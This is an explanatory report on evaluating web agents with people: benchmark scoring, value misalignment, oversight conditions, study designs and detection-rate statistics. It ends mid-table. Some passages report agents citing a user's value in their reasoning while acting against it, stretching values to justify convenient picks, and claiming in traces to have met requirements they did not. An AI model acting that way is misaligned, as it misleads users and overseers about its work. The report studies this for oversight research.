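# Human-centred evaluation of AI agents and how users oversee their choices

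## What does a human-centred evaluation of an AI agent measure?

Human-centred evaluation means testing AI agents with people as well as with automated checks. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal in plain language, plans steps towards it and carries them out with software tools. Developers usually report how many test tasks their agent finishes. Human-centred studies measure whether the agent did what its user wanted, and whether the user could see what it was doing and correct it when it went wrong. Both measures are especially important for web agents, AI systems that operate websites through a browser to carry out a user's task, because people now do so much everyday business in a browser and much of it involves spending money.

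### How a web agent works

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that most web agents share. The core of the design is a large language model, which interprets the user's instruction and the content of the page. A memory, or scratchpad, holds what the agent has found so far, and a set of tools turns the model's output into clicks, typing and scrolling. At each step, software passes the current page to the model, the model writes out some reasoning and picks an action, and the browser performs it. This loop repeats with the changed page until the model marks the task as done or the run reaches a step limit.

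In the *WebArena* test environment (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), reading a page means receiving its address, the open tabs and the page content. The content comes as HTML code, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the page's buttons, links and text. Each element can carry a number, so an action may be as short as "click [1582]", where 1582 is the "Add to Cart" button. The model chooses every action based on the instruction, the current page, its earlier actions and the pages it has already seen.

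An agent's trajectory is the sequence of actions it takes from the instruction to the end of the task. Users see only a trace of it, the record of plans, actions, reasoning text and screenshots that the product displays.

### How a benchmark scores it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic check for each. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates and take place on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system. Researchers run these sites on their own machines and reset them to the same starting point before each test.

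Zhou and colleagues write the score as a function $r(\mathbf{a}_1^T, \mathbf{s}_1^T)$, where $\mathbf{a}_1^T$ is the list of actions up to the last step $T$ and $\mathbf{s}_1^T$ is the list of states the websites passed through. In practice, if the task is a question, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. To pass, the answer must be identical to the reference, contain it, or mean the same thing as judged by a language model (so that "2:58" can match "2h58min"). If the task changes something, a script inspects the site's database or pages, for example to verify that an order exists after an instruction to place one. The share of tasks that pass is the task success rate. In 2023 the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, reached 14.41%, and people reached 78.24%.

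Scoring results avoids a flaw in earlier benchmarks, which compared the agent's clicks with a reference list and so penalised agents that reached the goal by another valid route. WebArena can check intermediate states, but it does so for evidence of the outcome. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) summarises the rule as judging the final state or answer, whatever the trajectory.

Later benchmarks have more reliable checks. WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses for its tests, has audited tasks and reference answers, and evaluators that give the same result every time. REAL-bench tests agents on replicas of consumer sites such as Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), it verifies actions by comparing the state of the site and uses a language model to judge information-finding tasks.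 These checks help to establish whether the agent reached the specified result, but not whether that result is what a user would have wanted.

### Two bookings, one score

Suppose a user types, "Book me a double room in Porto for the nights of 12 and 13 March, under €120 a night." Agent A sorts the results by price and books the cheapest, a non-refundable €74 room above a bar that plays music until three in the morning. Agent B filters for free cancellation, opens some guest reviews and books a €96 room on a side street. A script then checks the site's booking data and passes both agents, because each reserved a double room in Porto on the right nights and below the price limit.

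The user is travelling to a job interview that may move to another week, and she sleeps badly. Only Agent B has served her.

Her instruction was underspecified, meaning it left out details that affect which result she would accept. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that this is common, and that agents then fall back on tendencies from their training or guess from the user's earlier behaviour. Her wish for a quiet, refundable room is a preference, meaning it is concrete and specific to this task. It reflects a value, a stable principle that she cares about across tasks, which in her case is something like caution about costs she cannot recover. The same value might lead her to buy a laptop with a long warranty. Agent A completed the task, but its booking is a case of value misalignment, a mismatch between an agent's choices and its user's values or preferences.

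A traveller with fixed plans, earplugs and little money would choose Agent A's room over Agent B's, so the room is not a bad choice in itself. An evaluator could not tell the two travellers apart by inspecting the booking database. An evaluator also cannot derive a fixed set of preferences from a value. Frugality favours the non-refundable rate when the trip is certain and may favour the refundable one when it is in doubt. Gebreegziabher and colleagues make the same point about sustainability, which implies different actions in different settings.

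Asking users to state their preferences in advance solves only part of the problem, because people discover many of their wishes only when they see the options. Had the user asked for a refundable room, a benchmark could have checked for it, but few people would think to write "not above a bar" before a listing mentioned one. Agents also don't always follow stated preferences. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that they often do, but that discounts and advertisements on the page frequently override users' stated values and preferences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow. It proposed defining alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents that expresses abstract values and puts them into practice in varied contexts.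 The literature search ended in November 2023, so the review provides little evidence about current web agents, but its definition fits the hotel case well because the user and the agent would have had to settle the matter during the search.

The trajectory also matters because it can show risks that the final result doesn't. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) argues that scoring final responses solved real problems, and recommends adding to it only where interaction is part of the ability being tested. It says that where the process affects what counts as success, evaluators also need to know how the system gathered its evidence, which actions changed something, whether it detected its mistakes and what risks it took. Agent A could have saved the user's card details on an unfamiliar site, and a script that checked only for a reservation would still have passed it.

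### Judges, users and supervisors

People can play three roles in an evaluation, and what a study can find depends heavily on which role the researchers give them.

A judge reads trajectories after the agent has finished. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a human-grounded audit of all 165 tasks in a smaller edition of WebArena. The researchers split tasks into verifiable subgoals and inspected progress after each action. In the strongest setting they audited, an agent running GPT 5.5 failed 102 runs. Most of the failures were due to scrolling in loops, unfinished exploration, premature answers, badly formed actions or incomplete workflows. Developers can act on these problems, which can't be seen from a pass rate.

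Judges are also limited, however, because they work from the written instruction, as the script does. A judge who reads "under €120 a night" may well pass Agent A, or may fail it because of the judge's own taste in hotels. Judges also know they are there to give a verdict, and they have time to look, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what a busy customer would notice. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) warns that manual review of every trajectory makes evaluation expensive, slow and difficult to reproduce.

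In a human-centred evaluation, users work with the agent on a task and can report whether the result was useful to them. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people using commercial agents on the kinds of tasks vendors market them for, and argued that testing an agent's capability does not show whether people can direct it, oversee it and work with it. Such studies reveal misunderstandings, wasted effort and wishes missing from the task description. Their results can also contradict benchmarks, as *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) found for coding agents.

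Users cannot report faults they have not noticed. The traveller to Porto might give Agent A full marks on the day of the booking, then change her mind when she discovers the fault at two in the morning in March. Agents' work can contain many such silent errors, which produce no warning, failed check or other visible sign, and satisfaction ratings will not reflect them.

The supervisor's job is to catch errors. To measure how well people do this, researchers need to know beforehand which of the agent's results are faulty. They can then calculate the share of faulty results a person identifies (the detection rate) and the share of correct results the person wrongly rejects (the false-alarm rate). *UpBench* (2025) distinguishes people who collaborate with agents from people who supervise them. This distinction is worth keeping because someone may enjoy working with an agent and still be bad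 at spotting its mistakes.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in each decision, from a human on the loop, who watches an automated run and steps in when something looks wrong. The paper cites older research on automation in which passive monitoring reduced people's awareness of the situation and weakened their later interventions. Only a study that counts the errors people catch can therefore show whether their supervision is a safeguard. Its result applies to the interface and the errors in that study, since some errors are much easier to spot than others. For example, a booking in the wrong city is easier to notice than one above a bar. A high detection rate also does not show that the agent performs well, or that the work it gets right is what a user would have chosen.

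Outside the laboratory, one person often fills two of these roles. The traveller wants her room and is also the only person who can notice the bar.

### What oversight requires

Human oversight means that a person monitors, checks and corrects an agent's work before, during or after the task. Companies tend to present it as something users have by default. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it or take over the browser. Passi and Singh dispute this promise in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. They argue that oversight works only under four conditions.

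The user needs adequate knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail, such as by choosing the lowest price unless told otherwise. She needs sufficient observation, meaning that she can see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its result. She needs meaningful control, such as the power to restrict its access to data, require confirmation before a payment or forbid certain actions. She also needs to be able to pause, redirect, undo or stop the work before an error compounds, which for a non-refundable room means before the click on "Pay".

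Intervention depends on the other three. An approval request asks the user to allow or refuse an action. Suppose Agent A had stopped and sent one that read "Pay €148 for two nights?" The traveller could have refused, but the request would have given them no reason to. Passi and Singh report that the builders of the systems they observed favour intervention, and at times control, over knowledge and observation. They say this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

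Showing the user everything an agent does can give them too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. There is also a limit to how much control is useful, because a user who must spell out every important detail in advance loses most of the benefit of delegating.

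The primer draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. It used one fly's data to represent the whole group, but its figures happened to fall within the benchmark's tolerance. The team found the error only when it reviewed how the agent had reached those figures. The cases from this fieldwork show that a benchmark can pass work done by the wrong method. Because they come from one team of experts reviewing coding agents after the fact, they cannot show how often this happens, least of all on shopping sites.

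European law requires several of the same conditions for some systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems for effective human oversight during use. The design must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. The article sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex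 III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026), which names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. An agent that only books hotel rooms fits none of those five, so its maker may well have no duties to the traveller under Article 14.

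## How is a study with human participants and an agent set up?

Researchers who want to measure how well people direct and correct an agent have to decide how much of the agent's behaviour to control. A working agent behaves as it would in real use, but it may make a different mistake for each participant, or none at all. Researchers can instead stage the agent's behaviour so that every participant sees the same mistake, but the circumstances may never arise outside the laboratory. The main study designs differ in how they handle this trade-off.

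### From live agents to staged ones

In live use, participants give instructions to a working agent and respond to whatever it does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) began with a study of this kind. Twelve people each ran three set tasks at once in Magentic-UI, a research agent that lets users edit its plan, take over its browser and approve irreversible actions. They then ran a task of their own choosing. The researchers controlled the interface and the wording of the set tasks, but little else. Participants edited plans, tried again and changed their minds about what they wanted, so the researchers had to adjust what counted as a correct result for each person. Some runs hit technical faults or ran out of time, which left between nine and twelve usable attempts per task. Live use is the most realistic of the laboratory designs,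 but two participants may never face the same error.

Researchers can remove that variation by running the agent beforehand and showing everyone the same finished run. In their two later studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants a task, the agent's answer and a trace, and asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers already knew which answers were correct, so they could mix correct and incorrect ones in fixed proportions. They had to leave out tasks with no single right answer, which excludes most matters of taste. Participants also cannot intervene in a finished run, so the traveller to Porto would review her booking only after the agent had paid for the room.

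A pre-recorded run keeps the order and pace of the agent's work without revealing the outcome in advance. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative websites, had 22 people do eight tasks themselves and watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. The recordings spared participants long waits and removed chance differences in the agent's behaviour. Participants could pause the video to simulate the agent's requests for confirmation. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. Participants could not redirect the agent or take over the browser, so the researchers could record objections but not whether participants would have corrected the problem.

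In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher does part of what the system appears to do. J. F. Kelley introduced the term around 1980 in his doctoral work on natural-language interfaces, according to *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025). *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) used the method with 20 people, who booked holiday rentals or shopped through a chat window while a researcher played the agent. The six tasks covered ambiguity, errors and high risks, which a real agent might not have produced when needed in a 90-minute session. At the end, the researchers told participants how the study had worked.

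Researchers have less control over a study when the wizard improvises more. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, an accomplice triggered recorded messages in a set order, which fixed the timing and content of the supposed AI's advice. Live performance is harder to standardise. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) compared recorded and live human performances, and reported that the live performer's timing, gaze and reactions varied between participants despite a common script. A human wizard may also understand vague instructions better than any available agent, in which case participants are judging a more capable system than they could actually use.

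Some researchers simulate only one component. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used real agent runs in their later studies but wrote the explanatory notes by hand. They copied the agent's misstatements into the notes, so if the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, the notes marked it as met. Software writing such notes unaided could do worse.

Researchers have the most control over what participants can find when they plant the errors themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Each person got two correct results, two with a defect that passed the supplied checks, and two with a defect that made those checks fail. The researchers therefore knew where every defect was and could compare hidden defects with obvious ones. However, four of the six results were defective,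 and people who see that many errors may start looking for more. The defects the researchers chose may also be easier or harder to spot than those an agent makes by itself.

Logs of everyday use avoid this staging, because people are doing their own work with their own money. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research on real coding sessions that traced failures to mismatches between what developers intended and what agents understood, built or reported. But researchers who rely on logs control neither the tasks nor the errors, and they cannot calculate a detection rate until somebody has audited the results. Activity is also a poor sign of attention. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that users may be active out of routine or inactive because they are reading carefully.

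### Comparing one condition with another

Most of these studies compare conditions, such as two ways of displaying a trace. In a between-subjects design, each participant is assigned to only one condition. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a study of AI advice on word puzzles, could use this design because it had 290 participants to divide among five conditions. In a within-subject design, each participant experiences every condition, and researchers compare each person's results across conditions. This is valuable in small studies of oversight because some people check everything and others check almost nothing. In a between-subjects study with six people in each group, two unusually careful participants could create a difference unrelated to the display.

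When each participant takes every condition, the order can affect the result, because people learn, tire and grow suspicious as a session goes on. Counterbalancing means varying the order across participants. With three conditions, a third of the participants might take them in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. This is a Latin square, in which each condition appears once in every order and once in every position. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* used a Latin square to vary both its tasks and its conditions.

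Counterbalancing spreads practice and fatigue evenly across conditions, but one condition can still influence the next. In the three orders above, B comes immediately after A twice and never immediately before it, so if A made people suspicious, B would tend to benefit.

Tasks also need to be balanced across conditions, since participants can't fairly judge the same answer twice. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each of three summary formats had its own tasks, so a format could have done well because its tasks were easier. Their third study balanced the pairing of tasks and conditions across participants. *HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) had each of 12 people use three levels of agent autonomy on three scientific-visualisation tasks, and also balanced the assignments. However, the most interactive level included a component that learned from feedback, which was switched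 off in the middle level. Balancing could not show whether any difference between these two levels came from the added interaction or the learning.

### What researchers measure

Final success is the share of tasks on which the person and the agent together reach an acceptable result. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate describe the person's judgement of the agent's work. Studies are hard to compare because researchers count detections differently. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a hidden defect as caught only if the participant also resolved it, so their figure combines noticing with repairing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants in their second study answer that they had insufficient information, and realised during the study that this was a valid answer for several tasks. In their third study they accepted only "yes" or "no", which gives clearer rates but makes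 uncertain participants guess.

Time measures part of the effort oversight takes, and the measurement depends on when researchers stop timing. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the time participants spent thinking aloud and filling in answers, but in the third they stopped timing once participants submitted a verdict.

Participants rate their own confidence, from 1 to 5 in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues and from 1 to 7 in the one by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. This rating is most useful alongside correctness, because a person who is confident and wrong has little reason to look again. Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. A low workload score may mean that the display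 made checking easy or that the participant didn't check.

*Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) proposes five further measures, which score the person and the agent as a pair. The measures were designed for agents that suggest charts of complex data for an analyst to accept, reject or modify.

| Measure | Question | How researchers would calculate it |
|---|---|---|
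| Complementarity | Does the pair do better than either member alone? | Check that the pair's error score is below both the person's and the agent's |
| Intervention efficiency | How much human effort does the pair need? | Count the interventions needed to reach a target, and the improvement from each |
| Appropriate reliance | Does the person accept the right proposals? | Calculate acceptance rates separately for correct and incorrect proposals, and record how widely the pair searched |
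| Knowledge retention | Does the agent need less correction over time? | Count interventions in the next session, with and without the earlier feedback |
| Agency | Will experts keep using the agent? | Use questionnaires on creative support, trust and workload, including NASA-TLX |

Researchers can calculate the first four from interaction logs if they also have a reference answer to score against. Li and Nakahara tested these four only with a simulated analyst, a program whose expertise and readiness to accept proposals they set themselves. The reliance measure recovered the readiness they had set, which is evidence that the measure works. No people took part, and the questionnaire measure remains untested. The complementarity result depended on how they scored the charts. The simulated pair scored higher than either member alone in 34.7% of the combinations of settings, and in 67% with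 different weights in the quality score.

### Separating skill from suspicion

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal-detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell faulty work from correct work and how readily they call work faulty in general, and studies need to measure both.

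A supervisor reviews 40 runs by a booking agent, of which 20 are faulty and 20 are correct. She flags 8 of the faulty runs and 2 of the correct ones. Her detection rate $h$ is 8/20, or 0.40, and her false-alarm rate $f$ is 2/20, or 0.10. The usual measure of sensitivity, which Benk and Miller also use, is

$$d' = z(h) - z(f) = -0.25 - (-1.28) \approx 1.03$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. A $d'$ of 0 would mean that she flagged faulty and correct runs equally often. At 1.03 she has some ability to tell them apart, although she misses most of the faults. Her threshold, or criterion, is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(h) + z(f)]$, which comes to about 0.77. The positive value means that she wants a good deal of evidence before she flags anything.

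If the researchers had shown her only the 20 faulty runs, her detection rate would still be 40%, but so would that of a colleague who flagged two runs in every five without reading them. Another colleague who flagged everything would score 100%. With correct runs included, both colleagues would have a $d'$ of about 0. A study therefore needs correct runs to distinguish skill at detecting faults from a tendency to flag runs.

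Participants' threshold can also change without affecting overall accuracy. Benk and Miller's participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between conditions, but participants who received a recommendation from the AI accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those who had no AI help. Word puzzles are very different from supervising an agent, but the result is a good reason to report the threshold, $c$, as well as the number of correct answers.

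Readers also need to check how each study defines a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, but only where the person had first disagreed with the AI. If the supervisor were scored by acceptance in this way, her hit rate would be 0.90 and her false-alarm rate 0.60. Her $d'$ would still be 1.03, but $c$ would change sign.

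The formula also fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because $z$ is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) handles this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. If the supervisor had flagged none of the 20 correct runs, her corrected false-alarm rate would be 0.5/21, or about 0.024.

That study also uses Wilson intervals to show the uncertainty in both rates. For a rate $h$ based on $n$ independent judgements, the 95% interval is

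$$\frac{h + \frac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n} + \frac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{k^2}{n}}, \qquad k = 1.96$$

If the supervisor catches 8 of 20 faulty runs ($h = 0.40$, $n = 20$), the interval for the share of faults she catches runs from about 22% to 61%. If she caught 32 of 80, it would narrow to roughly 30% to 51%, so halving the interval's width takes about four times as many faulty runs.

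### From caught errors to better results

A caught error improves the result only if somebody repairs it, and a false alarm can spoil work that was right. The following formula is this report's own arithmetic, not a published measure. Let $p$ be the agent's own success rate, $b$ the share of false alarms that spoil a correct result, and $r$ the share of detected errors that the user or the agent repairs. Then

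$$\text{final success} = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)hr$$

The first term covers runs that were correct and stayed correct. The second covers faulty runs that the supervisor noticed and somebody repaired. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a fifth of false alarms spoil a result, and 70% of detected errors get repaired. With the supervisor's rates, final success is $0.80 \times 0.98 + 0.20 \times 0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.784 + 0.056 = 0.84$, so her work raises success by four percentage points. Using the two ends of the Wilson interval for $h$ gives a range of 0.81 to 0.87.

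The benefit of supervision shrinks as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct results to spoil. If the agent succeeded 95% of the time and nothing else changed, final success would be 94.5%, slightly worse than with no supervisor. Supervision breaks even when the agent succeeds about 93% of the time. The supervisor's flags also become less reliable outside the study. In the study, 8 of her 10 flags were right, but with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, only half would be, because she would flag 8% of all runs correctly and another 8% wrongly.

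The calculation assumes that she reviews every run and that $h$ and $f$ stay the same as errors become rarer, but people may check less when they seldom find anything. It also leaves out the time she spends reviewing and counts all errors as equally serious, although a supervisor who catches only errors in non-refundable bookings may be worth keeping even if she spoils a few cheap ones.

### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

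Many participants in these studies are young, educated and comfortable with technology. All those in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked for a large technology firm and had used agents before. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* recruited through social media and word of mouth, and about 95% of its participants had a degree. *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for web agents, recruited 14 people with an average age of 23 through WeChat groups. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues wore eye-tracking glasses, so they had to be able to work without prescription glasses. They were aged 19 to 35. Such groups may know more than most customers about how agents fail, or may trust agents more, so their detection rates are weak evidence of the public's. Online panels can reach a wider range of people. Benk and Miller's participants, recruited through the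 online panel Prolific, had an average age of 42.

Small samples leave large effects in doubt, so a null result from a small study does not show that two designs work equally well. Ai and colleagues found that tasks took 9.8 minutes on average at the most autonomous setting and 13.5 at the most interactive, but with 12 people the differences between settings were not statistically significant. They say a study this size can detect only large within-subject effects. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness and report effect sizes with intervals. Their interval for a new display's effect on accuracy ran from a moderate loss to a large gain.

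Several judgements from one person usually provide less information about the population than the same number from different people, because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 usable results on hidden defects, from 36 people. If each person catches either every fault or none, 40 judgements from 10 people contain no more information about the population than 10 judgements, one from each. Mixed-effects models, which Benk and Miller used, account for this by estimating a separate baseline for each participant. The Wilson interval above does not account for it, and describes only one supervisor.

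A study samples tasks as well as participants. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. A different set of six tasks could have produced a very different average, however many people took part.

Role-play may change how carefully participants check an agent's work, and a larger sample cannot fix this. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* entered fictional personal details, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues told theirs to imagine that they had requested the tasks. Nobody in either study had to live with the agent's choices, so people may check less than they would at home. They may also check more, because they know that someone is watching and they have nothing else to do. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many participants checked by doing the task again themselves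 in the browser. Several wanted a quicker way to check, since they would not make the same effort in everyday life.

What researchers tell participants also affects how they behave. Asking "Is this result correct?" makes people look for faults. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* did not tell participants that it was studying manipulative design, so that they would behave more naturally.

Role-play also removes many of the preferences an agent is supposed to serve. A participant told to book a double room in Porto has no interview that might be rescheduled and no history of sleeping badly. Researchers can write these details into the instructions, but a real user would have left them unsaid. They can instead let participants bring their own tasks, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did at the end of their first study, but then no two participants will be doing the same thing.

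## Do web agents act on the values and preferences users state?

Researchers can test whether an agent serves its user's values by writing a value or preference into its instructions and checking whether its choices change. This doesn't require recruiting users. Gebreegziabher and colleagues ran this test on four web agents. Stating a value generally changed what the agents did, but they often took a convenient option and justified it in terms of that value.

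Most research on value alignment is about values that many people share. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 200 publications and sorted values into universal, national or industry, and organisational levels. It left out the values of individuals, which matter most when an agent shops for one person.

### How the study worked

The agents used replicas of Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow, which avoid the anti-bot checks and changing advertisements of the live sites. A small language model ranked the search results, as a recommender system would. The 14 tasks included buying milk, picking a coffee shop to work from, renting a car for a family holiday and buying a house near Chicago. Promotional badges appeared in six of the tasks.

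Each instruction introduced Sarah, a 30-year-old, and defined one of her values or preferences. The six values were universalism (concern for all people and for nature), frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition and innovation. The six preferences were cost savings, health consciousness, luxury, self-service, vegan products and support for local businesses. The boundary between the two is loose, since health consciousness can also guide a person across many tasks. In a baseline condition, the agents received only the task.

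Three of the four agents combined a language model (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek V3.1) with Browser-use, open-source software for operating a browser. The fourth was OpenAI's Operator. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents.

About a quarter of the runs did not reach the final page, and the researchers discarded them. That left 427 runs: 220 with a stated value, 152 with a preference and 55 with neither. If the four agents each did the 14 tasks once without a stated value or preference, only one of those 56 runs was discarded. Nearly all the discarded runs would then have had a stated value or preference, so stating one may have made agents less likely to finish.

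### How the researchers judged alignment

The researchers coded each outcome by how consistent it was with the stated value or preference. An agent could act on frugality by buying the cheapest item or applying a discount filter, and on universalism by choosing a shorter flight with lower emissions.

They also compared the agent's written reasoning with its actions, and labelled each pair as aligned, partial or misaligned. Suppose Sarah values tradition and wants a coffee shop. If the agent chose one because its description says a family has run it for decades, that would be aligned. Choosing one with high ratings, assuming old favourites score well, would be partial because ratings are a weak proxy for tradition. Ignoring tradition and taking the first result would be misaligned.

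Three researchers each coded a different part of the data, so the study could not measure how often they agreed. They also judged on behalf of Sarah, an imaginary user, and a real person who values tradition might reject a café that they accepted. *AgenticShop* (2026), a benchmark for personalised shopping, used real people's ratings to test its checklists of user preferences. It gave a language model one user's checklist and two products that the user had rated, one high and one low. If the checklist was accurate, the model should be able to identify the higher-rated product.

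To compare trajectories, Gebreegziabher and colleagues broke each one into pairs of consecutive actions. The trajectory search, filter, select contains two pairs: search–filter and filter–select. The trajectory search, filter, filter, select contains those two and filter–filter. Counting each pair gives the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), whose cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1\times1 + 1\times1 + 0\times1}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{3}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.82$$

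A similarity of 1 means that two trajectories contain the same pairs in the same proportions, and 0 means that they share none.

Runs with the same value or preference had an average similarity of 0.17, compared with 0.08 for runs with different ones. A similarity of 0.17 is low, though the researchers describe it as high consistency within a value. Two seven-action runs, each with six different pairs of consecutive actions, would score 0.17 if they shared one pair. Some of the difference may come from the tasks. A preference for vegan products applies to only a few of them, so two vegan runs are more likely to have used the same website.

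### The gap between reasoning and action

When users stated a value, agents often chose something other than the generic option, which was usually the first on the screen. For example, they picked organic products when the value was universalism and family-owned businesses when it was tradition. Agents given a value mostly interpreted the page in light of the user's motives, while those given a preference took more literal steps. When GPT-4o was given a preference for buying headphones, it searched for "discount headphones" and applied a price filter.

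In other runs, the agent mentioned the value in its reasoning but did not act on it, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the reasoning-action gap. One agent, told that Sarah valued tradition, wrote that it would look for long-established cafés, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Agents also stretched the meaning of a value to fit what was available, for example by reasoning that organic milk was innovative. When buying headphones for a frugal Sarah, agents consistently took the first item with a discount badge, even when comparable headphones cost less.

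The frugality example also shows a weakness in the coding. If applying a discount filter counts as frugal, an agent can pass while paying more than it needed to.

The prompt may have widened the gap, because it told agents to report how they were thinking about Sarah's value. Mentions of tradition in the reasoning may therefore show only that the agent followed this instruction. Users could mistake such reasoning for evidence of a good choice, though whether they can tell the difference is a separate question.

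Agents do better when a request is concrete and easy to check, such as "under €120 a night", than when they must decide what a user means by "I'm careful with money". In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents eight products and asked for a particular colour or brand, or a price within a budget. The newest models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no errors.

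### What agents choose when users state no preference

In the baseline condition, agents mostly chose items that were cheap, discounted, highly rated or marked as bestsellers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues interpret this as a default towards frugality and conformity. On average, the chosen headphones were at the 9th percentile of available prices, the milk at the 28th and the shoes at the 42nd. These figures come from only about a dozen purchases, made by four agents across three shopping tasks.

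The test sites may have contributed to this default. The model that ranked the search results had instructions to consider price, value and signs of quality, so agents that took the first result would have tended to buy inexpensive, well-reviewed products.

Other studies have found a similar pattern on different sites. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that agents choosing between Amazon sellers gave most weight to rating and price, even without guidance. Amazon's system for picking a default seller heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped. An agent's default choice may therefore suit many customers better than the platform's.

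Models also differ in their defaults. When Allouah and colleagues asked agents to choose for "a typical person", Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. All three favoured products in the top row of the page, but they preferred different columns. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference moved from the bottom row to the top when the official release replaced a preview version. An update could therefore change what an agent buys even if the user has changed nothing.

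*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how agents and people choose from pairs of similar products. It tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made 50 choices each from the same pairs. Price, rating, viewing order and persuasive messages each changed people's choices by between 4 and 10 percentage points on average, while some effects on agents exceeded 90 points.

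Agents may be less irrational than these figures suggest. If the user has stated no preference, always buying the cheaper of two similar products is reasonable, yet it would produce a very large price effect. The 30 people also had different tastes, which partly cancel out in an average, whereas repeated runs of one model are more like asking the same person again. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the related point that earlier studies of shopping agents, including the one by Allouah and colleagues, do not show that the product a model selects is the one that benefits the individual user.

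### Promotional badges and shorter runs

Agents took fewer steps on tasks with badges for discounts, bestsellers and popular choices. Gebreegziabher and colleagues reported these average step counts:

| Agent | Value stated, no badges | Value stated, badges | Preference stated, no badges | Preference stated, badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
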